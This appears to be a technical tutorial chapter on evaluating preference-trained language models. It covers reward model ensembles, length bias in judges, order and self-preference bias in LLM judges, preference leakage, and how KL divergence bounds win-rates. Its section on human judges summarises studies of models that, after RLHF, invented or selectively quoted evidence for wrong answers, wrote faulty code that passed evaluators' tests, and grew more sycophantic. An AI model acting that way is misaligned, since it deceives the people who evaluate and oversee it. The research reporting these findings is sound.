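If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce the effect of each mistake. In the four-response example, suppose we pair the original reward model, which gives D a score of 3, with one that scores D correctly, at −1. The average score for D is then 1. Training on the averages at β = 0.5 gives a model that answers D less than 3% of the time and has a gold win-rate of 80.9%, up from 35.4%. If the second reward model also gives D a score of 3, the average stays at 3 and averaging changes nothing.

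The evidence on real ensembles is mixed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on data with 25% label noise. Performance under the ensembles stayed close to its best even when training was extended to 10,000 steps, and they concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop early. The benefit persisted with 35% noise. However, the labels were synthetic, and their random noise didn't reproduce the consistent preference for a particular style of response that human labels can contain.

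Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy on held-out human preferences was less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

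Eisenstein and colleagues criticize Bai and colleagues' split-data test because both of its reward models may start from the same pretrained network. When one reward model picked responses, others from the same pretraining run scored those responses higher than reward models from different runs did. The gap Bai and colleagues measured may therefore understate the exploitation.

For the same reason, ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries, selection by a single reward model gave an average win-rate of 85.3%, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared pretraining run and 90% for one with separate runs. These figures came from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a prompted PaLM 2 model as a judge, taking a majority vote over eight answers in each order. Ensembles still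 helped under this judge, but reinforcement learning showed more overoptimisation, with win-rates that fell as models moved further from the starting model. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model can therefore overstate progress, even when it is larger and more accurate.

No ensemble removed the flaws that all its members shared. In the data for the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of responses were formatted as lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded summaries for being consistent with their source, the summaries became short and left out numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of contradicting the source.

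Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is supposed to show that their scores are unreliable, and some methods subtract a penalty when the scores diverge. This fails if every reward model scores lists too highly, because the scores then agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about close calls that resemble their training data but make errors in the same direction on responses far from it, and reinforcement learning moves the language model toward such responses.

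Training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so later work has explored ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share one network and differ only in their output layers, ensembles of LoRA adapters (small add-on modules), and a method that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. These approaches generally save compute by starting from a single pretrained network, so they lose the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which mattered most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

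### Longer answers

Bias toward length is the best-studied flaw that reward models and judges share. In the Reddit data, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, yet reinforcement learning doubled the length. One reward model in *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) ranked summary pairs correctly 71.7% of the time when the better summary was longer, but 33.7% of the time on the contrasting subset, presumably the pairs in which the better summary was shorter. If the judge in the evaluation also favors longer answers, the added length produces wins whether or not the answers improved.

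Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, changed a model's win-rate by changing only its prompt. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's responses with those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline. The baseline model's win-rate against its own ordinary responses was 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise. The gain from asking for detail was as large as many that developers report for preference training.

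Their correction estimates what the win-rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins on prompt } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the judge's preference, and the tanh function makes each further increase in the length difference count for less. The term $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much that difficulty matters for the model being evaluated. The remaining term, θ, is the model's advantage at equal length. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over prompts gives the length-controlled win-rate.

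Suppose training adds only padding, so θ is 0. Suppose also that φ is 1 and prompts do not differ in difficulty. If the trained model's response to a prompt is one standard deviation longer, the judge prefers it with probability σ(0.76), or 68%. Removing the length term lowers that probability to 50%.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The correction also changed the ranking of other models substantially. A Mistral model trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16 had a raw win-rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for a version of GPT-4 whose answers were less than half as long. After correction, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and the GPT-4 version 30.2%.

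Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the improvement was not significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.07$). Arena users may themselves favour longer answers, so agreement with their votes doesn't show that the correction removed the bias.

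#### What length control can hide

Length control removes real improvements along with padding when both make answers longer. A longer answer may be better because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, and the regression can attribute that benefit to length. Length control can also hide a real fault, since a model that has become tediously wordy may look fine in an estimate that assumes equal lengths, even though users receive its answers at their actual length.

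The estimate also requires both shorter and longer responses from the model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this condition, which statisticians call positivity. Suppose the trained model's responses are 400 characters longer on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The tanh term is then close to 1 on almost every prompt, and the data can determine only the sum θ + φ. A raw win-rate of 70% could equally be due entirely to better responses, for a corrected figure of 70%, or entirely to length, for a corrected figure of 50%.

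Dubois and colleagues add a penalty on large values of φ, which favours the first reading in such a case. They added it because a developer could otherwise cut poor responses to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to their length. This trick raised the win-rate of one set of GPT-4 responses from 3.7% to 25.9%, and the penalty reduced the inflated figure to 12.2%.

Evaluators can avoid relying on extrapolation by asking both models for shorter and longer responses, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests. They should also report the average lengths next to the raw and corrected win-rates. Lists, headings and a confident tone can sway a judge even when the responses are equally long. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include such features, but only if someone measures them.

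### Language models as judges

Prompted language models are popular judges because they are cheap and need no preference data. Their most basic weakness is that their verdicts depend on the order of the two responses. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, judge one another's responses to 194 prompts. Every judge saw every pair in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. The judges chose the response shown first 77.8% of the time. If an evaluator always showed the trained model's response first, judges like these could give that model a win-rate of nearly 78% even if training had changed nothing.

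Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred response with probability $p$ each time contradicts itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. The rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma. Gemma's rate matches that of a judge that ignores what the responses say and picks the first one 88% of the time. These are 2024 models, so current judges may be more consistent, but the test is simple enough to repeat on any judge.

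The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict reverses. This removes the advantage of going first, but it also pulls the win-rate towards 50%. With reversals in 55.4% of pairs, a model that won all the remaining comparisons would have a win-rate of only 72.3%. With Gemma as the judge, the maximum would be 60.6%. Evaluators should therefore report the reversal rate, because the meaning of a 55% win-rate depends on how often the judge reverses.

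#### Judges that favour their own family

Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured responses from their own model family by an average of 6.7 percentage points across four families. They measured this bias by comparing the support a family's responses received from the related judge with the support they received from the other judges. The bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The overall bias remained when they controlled for quality using human verdicts. They had first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but this mixed bias with quality. Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so Qwen appeared to be biased by 16 points and Yi not at all.

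*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same pattern in answers to medical questions, again by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Every judge in the study ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names did not prevent this. A count of first places would not have revealed Qwen's favouritism, because its answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

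Familiarity may partly explain why judges favor text from related models. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they gave to tokens of other text. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues warn that the figure doesn't establish a cause.

When the opponent is the starting model, both models belong to the same family, so much of this bias should cancel. The bias matters more when the opponent comes from a different family, as on AlpacaEval, or when the preference training used labels from the judge or a related model.

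In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favors models trained on its own data. They trained pairs of student models, one on data from GPT-4o and the other on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had both GPT-4o and Gemini judge the students. To calculate a student's leakage score, they take its win-rate from the judge that supplied its training data, subtract the average of the two judges' win-rates, and divide by that average. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win-rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

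The score was 23.6% for Mistral students that imitated the judges' responses, and 5.2% for students that first learned from human-written examples and were then trained with DPO on pairs the judges had labelled. The second figure is more relevant to preference training, because anything a model learns during supervised fine-tuning is also present in the starting model. At an average win-rate of 50%, a score of 5.2% means the judges' win-rates differ by about five points, which is enough to make a null result look like an improvement.

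Leakage was smaller, but still present, when the judge was a different model from the same developer as the data generator. In the imitation experiments, the leakage score was 8.9% with a judge from the same series as the generator and 2.8% with one from an older series. Leakage did not appear in every pairing, and it was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Li and colleagues also found that judges did no better than chance at recognising responses from their own student models. A small classifier trained for the task could tell three students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the responses carried traces of their source. Rewriting the responses to remove stylistic features cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pairing from 17.5% to 9.0%. An evaluator therefore can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether a response looks familiar, and it is safer to choose a judge that had no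 part in making the training data.

### People as judges

Researchers usually check automatic judges against human verdicts, but people often disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues had graduate-level researchers in language processing label 400 pairs without knowing which model wrote each response. They excluded one annotator for poor quality, and the remaining two gave the same verdict on 66.5% of pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Because the inconsistency is biased in a particular direction, collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't average it away.

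People's biases can also affect both the training data and the evaluation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines why models often become more likely to agree with users' mistakes after preference training. It proves that this sycophancy increases when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses, and it traces that overrepresentation to the preference data. If the annotators who labelled the data preferred responses that agreed with them, similar annotators are likely to count sycophantic responses as wins in the evaluation.

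More seriously, training may teach a model to convince evaluators that its wrong answers are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about long passages and programming problems for which they could establish the correct answer independently. They recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 computing and engineering students for the programming task. Evaluators in the reading task saw which of two answers the model chose and its argument for that choice, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Those in the programming task had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

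On the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model specific to the task and another against a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. Their results for the two models and the programming model were:

| | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
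| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. On reading questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers after training with the task-specific reward, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% with the general one, up from 46.7%. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for their wrong answers. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read.

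These were 7-billion-parameter models, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models or to judges with more time. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they knew the correct answers. All three models would have seemed to improve if they had looked only at approval. Developers who rely on human win-rates can still usefully copy this design by including prompts with checkable answers and measuring whether correctness rises along with approval.

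## What KL divergence from the starting model measures

A win-rate measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's responses, but not how much those responses have changed. The size of the change matters because preference training can damage abilities that the judge never checks. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) want a small KL divergence because a model that stays close to its starting point should keep most of its abilities. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, the KL penalty acts like continued training on the supervised task alongside the new one.

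### Definition and units

For one prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \mid x) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The overall figure is the average of this quantity over a set of prompts. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

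In the four-response example with β = 1, the sum has four terms:

| | Starting model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Trained probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.104 | −1.344 | −0.1402 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.248 | −0.344 | −0.0853 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.386 | 0.656 | 0.2530 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.262 | 1.656 | 0.4339 |

The total is 0.461 nats. The same calculation gives 0.113 nats for β = 2 and 1.456 nats for β = 0.5. A model that always answered D would have a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.00 nats, from the starting model, which is the maximum for any model restricted to these four responses.

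These KL divergences can be read as measures of how strongly a response indicates which model wrote it. Suppose someone sees ten responses from the β = 1 model and has to decide whether the trained model or the starting model wrote them. On geometric average, each response multiplies the odds in favour of the trained model by $e^{0.461}$, or 1.59, so ten responses typically turn even odds into about 100 to 1. Ten responses from the β = 2 model typically give only about 3 to 1.

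The average KL over prompts doesn't show how evenly the model changed. An average of 2 nats could come from 2 nats on every prompt, or from 20 nats on a tenth of them and zero on the rest. The average also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the set, so a small KL on requests for advice is not evidence that the model still writes code as it did before preference training.

### Why the direction matters

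KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, called the reverse KL, averages over the trained model's responses, while the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the starting model's responses. For the β = 0.5 model, the reverse KL is 1.456 nats and the forward KL is 1.729 nats.

The gap can be much larger. If the trained model never answers A and gives B, C and D in their old proportions, each of the three is 1/0.6 times as probable as before, so the reverse KL is log(1/0.6), or 0.511 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the starting model often answers A and the trained model never does. The reverse KL is infinite if the trained model gives a response that the starting model never gives. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states that the reverse KL is finite only when there is no such response. Language models assign every sequence of tokens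 at least a tiny probability, so in practice the figure is large instead of infinite.

Reverse KL therefore rises a lot when a model gives responses that the reference model rarely would, but only a little when it stops giving some of the reference model's responses. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both reverse and forward KL in reinforcement learning runs that had reached overoptimisation, using the best model known so far as the reference. Strengthening the penalty on reverse KL reduced it sharply, but forward KL fell much more slowly. The models stayed within the reference model's range of responses but dropped other valid ways of reasoning.

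### Whole responses and single tokens

A language model builds the probability of a response token by token, so the log-ratio for a response is a sum of log-ratios for its tokens:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose each response in the example has two tokens, and the first separates A and B from C and D. The starting model produces the C-or-D token 25% of the time and the β = 1 model produces it 65% of the time. This difference contributes 0.350 nats. The second token, which determines the response within each pair, contributes 0.111 nats, for the total of 0.461.

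In training software, the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies at every token, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

KL divergence can be reported as a total per response or an average per token, and confusing the two leads to large errors. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a total of 10 nats. If training doubles the length of the answers and the average stays at 0.05, the total doubles to 20 nats.

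The average per token can be calculated in two ways. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 1,000, and each has a total log-ratio of 5 nats. Dividing the combined 10 nats by 1,010 tokens gives 0.0099 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives 0.5 and 0.005, which average to 0.25. The objective in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, averages within each response. The results in the rest of this section use totals for whole responses.

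### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It changes the distribution of responses without training, and its win-rate and KL have simple formulas. This makes it a useful baseline for trained models.

If no two responses have the same reward and each response has a negligible probability, we can replace each response with its rank $u$, the share of the starting model's responses that score lower. The starting model's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so the density of its rank is $nu^{n-1}$.

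For the win-rate, imagine $n+1$ responses from the starting model, of which $n$ go to the best-of-n side and one to the opponent. The opponent wins only if its single response is the best of them all, and the chance of that is $1/(n+1)$. The win-rate of best-of-n by the reward it selects on is therefore

$$W_n = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

For the KL, the ratio of the two densities at rank $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, and its logarithm is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. The average of $\log u$ over the winner's rank is $-1/n$, which gives

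$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 4$, the win-rate is 80% and the KL is 0.636 nats.

#### When the formulas are only upper limits

Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound, though researchers had for years used it as if it were exact for any model. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. As $n$ grows, the probability that best-of-n gives the good response approaches 1, and the true KL approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The win-rate levels off at 75%, because half the comparisons are ties between identical good responses.

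The four-response example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Best-of-4 by proxy reward gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.026, 0.291, 0.498 and 0.185. Its KL is 0.573 nats instead of 0.636, and its win-rate is 77.7% instead of 80%. At $n = 1{,}000$ the KL formula gives 5.91 nats, almost twice the largest KL possible in this example.

Both errors come from drawing the same response more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ and the win-rate formula overstates the win rate by at most $(n-1)\delta/2$. With δ at one in a million and $n = 100$, these limits are 0.02 nats and 0.005 percentage points. The formulas are close to exact for long answers but inaccurate for short factual ones. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as a request for the capital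 of France, the KL formula already overstated the divergence at around 20 samples.

These win-rates count each tie as half a win. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, count ties as wins, which would raise the example's best-of-4 win-rate from 77.7% to 88.7%. Counting ties as losses would lower it to 66.6%. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch prove that $n/(n+1)$ always lies between the win-rate that counts ties as losses and the one that counts them as wins.

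An overstated KL makes a method look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues note that published comparisons using the formula therefore understated how much best-of-n achieves for its divergence.

### The most improvement that a given KL allows

The next step is to find the highest win-rate that any model can reach at a given KL. Gui and colleagues solve this by noticing that the win-rate is the average rank of the trained model's responses. The problem is then the one from the beginning of preference training, reward minus β times KL, with rank in place of reward. Its solution has the same exponential form. The best density at rank $u$ is proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $c = 1/\beta$, and dividing by its integral makes it

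$$\frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c - 1}$$

Averaging $u$ over this density gives the win-rate, and averaging the logarithm of the density gives the KL:

$$W = \frac{e^c}{e^c - 1} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{c}{e^c - 1} + \frac{c\,e^c}{e^c - 1} - 1$$

As $c$ rises from zero, the pair traces out the optimal frontier, from a win-rate of 50% at zero nats towards 100%. Best-of-n lies almost on it:

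| n | Win-rate of best-of-n | KL (nats) | Highest win-rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.204 | 89.0% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.175 | 98.5% |

The gap is widest at $n = 2$ and is under one point even there.

Other selection rules achieve a lower win-rate for the same KL. Beirami and colleagues analyse one that keeps sampling until a response reaches a threshold. If a share $w$ of the starting model's responses reach it, the KL is $\log(1/w)$ and the win-rate is $1 - w/2$. With $w$ at one half, the win-rate is 75% at 0.693 nats, while best-of-4 achieves a higher win-rate with less KL. But the threshold rule needs only two samples on average. With $w$ at one quarter, it averages four samples, the same number as best-of-4, and reaches a win-rate of 87.5% at 1.386 nats. A developer may prefer this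 rule if limiting computation matters more than staying close to the starting model.

#### Using the frontier as a check

At a KL of 0.5 nats, the highest possible win-rate against the starting model is 77.4%. If a report gives a win-rate of 85% and a KL of 0.5 nats, at least one number is wrong, or they describe different things.

The ceiling holds even without the assumptions behind the derivation. Ties lower the achievable win-rate, as in the example, and so does an uneven spread of KL across prompts, because each further nat raises the win-rate by less than the one before. The ceiling also holds for human judges with divided or circular preferences, if their verdicts depend only on the two responses. Within any group of responses, the members' win-rates against each other average one half, so no judge can spread the responses' standings more widely than a strict ranking does. But a judge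 that favours whichever response comes first can push the win-rate above the ceiling if the trained model's response always comes first.

When a reported win-rate is too high to be possible at the reported KL, common reasons are that a per-token KL was presented as a total, the KL was estimated from too few samples, or the two figures came from different sampling settings. For instance, the β = 1 model from the example has a KL of 0.461 nats at temperature 1, which limits its win-rate at that temperature to 76.4%. At temperature 0 it beats the starting model every time. The two models never give the same answer at that setting, so the KL between them is infinite.

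For the three trained models in the example, sampled at temperature 1, the figures are consistent:

| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.113 | 0.461 | 1.456 |
| Highest possible win-rate | 63.6% | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| Win-rate by proxy reward | 62.6% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Win-rate by gold reward | 54.8% | 53.5% | 35.4% |

The proxy win-rates are just below the maximum that the KL divergence allows, because training used that divergence to increase proxy reward. The KL divergence also sets a minimum, because a model could diverge just as far by favouring the worst responses. At 1.456 nats, the win-rate by any judge must lie between 8.6% and 91.4%. KL divergence therefore limits how much better or worse the model can have become, but doesn't show which happened. It sets no such limit on mean reward, because a single rare response can have an arbitrarily high score.

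The β = 1 model falls short of the ceiling partly because four responses produce many ties, and partly because it was trained on raw rewards. Training on each response's standing against the starting model gives the highest win-rate for a given KL. At the same KL of 0.461 nats, it raises the proxy win-rate from 74.7% to 75.4% and the gold win-rate from 53.5% to 61.2%. D's raw reward is a full point higher than C's, but their standings are closer, at 0.975 and 0.85, so training favours D less and the model gives it 19% of the time instead of 26%. Balashankar and colleagues also found in experiments that training on standings reduced the exploitation of reward models.

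### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n is nearly optimal but requires generating $n$ samples for every answer. Gui and colleagues therefore trained a model to produce similar answers from a single sample. Their method, BoNBoN, samples $n$ responses per prompt from the starting model and trains on the best and the worst.

One part of the loss raises the probability of the best response, as in supervised fine-tuning. Used alone, this barely improved on the starting model. The other part comes from IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two log-ratios towards a fixed target. For best-of-n the right target follows from theory, since the average gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples is

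$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)}\right] = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the best-of-n distribution. For $n = 8$ the target is 18.15 nats, and the developer doesn't have to search for a good β. The IPO part has a weakness of its own. It constrains only the gap, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the worse one falls further. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and Gui and colleagues saw it go to very long responses. The supervised part prevents this by keeping the best response probable.

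The BoNBoN experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and two datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and the Reddit summaries. They compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, each trained either on the original pairs or on the best and worst of eight samples. BoNBoN reached higher win-rates than any of these at the same estimated KL. DPO and IPO could match its win-rates at some values of β, but only by moving much further from the starting model, and in some cases their responses were nearly twice as long on average.

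The comparison between methods is fair because the same reward model judged all of them. But that reward model had also labelled the training data, so the win-rates are proxy win-rates. They show that BoNBoN optimises a given reward efficiently, but not whether people would prefer its outputs.

Repeating best-of-$n$ selection quickly moves a model away from where it started. The best of four responses, each already the best of four, is the best of sixteen, so five rounds with $n = 4$ amount to best-of-1,024, with a KL of 5.93 nats from the starting model. Yang and colleagues analyse such repeated schemes, including one that mixes some of the starting model back in each round and settles at a balance between win-rate and KL.

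### What a KL figure misses

A useful inequality follows from sorting responses into two classes, for example harmful and harmless. If the starting model gives a response of the first class with probability $q$ and the trained model with probability $p$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that, for good and bad responses, the total KL is the KL over the two classes plus the average KL within them. The total is therefore at least the KL over the classes, and the two are equal if the proportions within each class stay the same. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* derives the same inequality for any number of classes.

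Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to one in a thousand. A service that answers a million requests a day would go from one harmful answer a day to a thousand. Harmful responses would contribute at least 0.001 × log 1,000, or 0.0069 nats, to the KL, and all other responses at least −0.0010, so the total could be as small as 0.006 nats. It can be this small because the KL is an average over responses, and the thousandfold increase affects only one response in a thousand.

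A KL penalty during training can be better at limiting such a response than a KL measurement is at detecting it. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises a response's odds a thousandfold only if the reward model scores it about 7 points above the rest. If the reward model overrates a response by that much, the penalty fails to prevent the increase, and the resulting KL still looks harmless.

Changes that nobody would mind can raise the KL far more. If the trained model opens every answer with a heading that the starting model used once in a thousand answers, the KL is at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is over a thousand times the KL from the harmful change. Training also adds 6.9 nats if it makes the model always choose the same wording in ten independent places where the starting model used two wordings equally often.

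Answers can also become much longer with only a small KL divergence. If a tenth of the starting model's responses are at least twice the usual length, a model that draws only from that tenth has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the starting model. Users would notice the change at once, but you couldn't tell from the KL divergence alone that responses had become longer. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length between their trained models that the estimated KL did not reflect. They note that models with the same KL can behave very differently, and they tracked average response length alongside KL in their own experiments.

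The inequality also shows how much of a model's existing ability is preserved when the KL is small. If the starting model has an 80% chance of answering each question in a set correctly, and the KL on those questions is 0.02 nats, the trained model's accuracy cannot fall below about 72%. But a model that always answers wrongly can have a KL of only log 5, or 1.61 nats. A KL as large as that of best-of-16 therefore can't rule out the complete loss of an ability, so developers have to test for that directly.

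### Whether current training still uses the penalty

Most recent recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses per prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. According to Lambert, PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. He notes that developers also use the penalty when training reasoning models on checkable answers.

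That second use became contested in 2025. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system for long chains of reasoning, removed the KL term because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaced the learned reward model with a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one. *Gazal-R1* (2025) also set β to zero when training a medical reasoning model, adding that the model diverges substantially with or without the penalty and that a copy of the starting model takes up memory and computing time. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues on more principled grounds that a learned reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, whereas a program that checks an answer doesn't have this limit.

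The KL penalty also protects abilities that the reward does not measure. *APO* (2025) compared runs with and without it for models that reason about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on a mathematics benchmark for most of the run, then declined as it forgot earlier knowledge. The model trained with the penalty kept improving and did better on general benchmarks throughout. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same danger, because nothing in the objective refers to the original model when β is zero.

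*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term got worse during training when rewards were sparse. But the paper's KL penalty measures divergence from the model that produced the latest batch of samples, so the result supports limiting the size of each update, not the distance from the starting model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* combines reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning. It keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better.

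Where a KL penalty remains, it may be too weak to hold the model near its starting point. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common coefficient β in training with checkable answers. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, shows that with a reward of 0 or 1 and a penalty on whole responses, the optimal policy can make an output at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. That limit is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 70 billion at β = 0.04, which is almost no constraint. Practical recipes rescale rewards and average over tokens, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that small coefficients affect how fast a model moves away from its starting point more than where it ends up.

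Other training methods keep the KL penalty but change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets the reference model to keep long training runs stable, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regularly replaces it with the current model. With learned rewards, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the reference model worked better than using a lower β from the start or lowering β in steps during training.

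After a reset, the penalty measures divergence from the new reference rather than from the starting model. In the four-response example, training to the optimum at β = 1, resetting the reference and training again at β = 1 produces the same model as training once at β = 0.5. The penalty is 0.461 nats in the first round and 0.308 in the second, which add up to 0.769, but the final model is 1.456 nats from the starting model. To measure that divergence, developers have to keep the original supervised checkpoint and compare the final model with it.

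## Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence is easy to add up by hand when there are only four possible responses, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different responses of exactly twenty tokens, and language models can give much longer answers. The sum in the definition covers responses of every length, so it has infinitely many terms. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note that efficient exact algorithms exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but that we should not expect one for neural networks.

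A language model can't list all its responses, but it can compute the probability of any one of them. That is enough for a Monte Carlo estimate. Sample a response from the trained model, run the same tokens through both models, and record the log-probability that each model gives to each token. The differences add up to the log-ratio for the whole response. Then repeat this for many responses and prompts and take the average:

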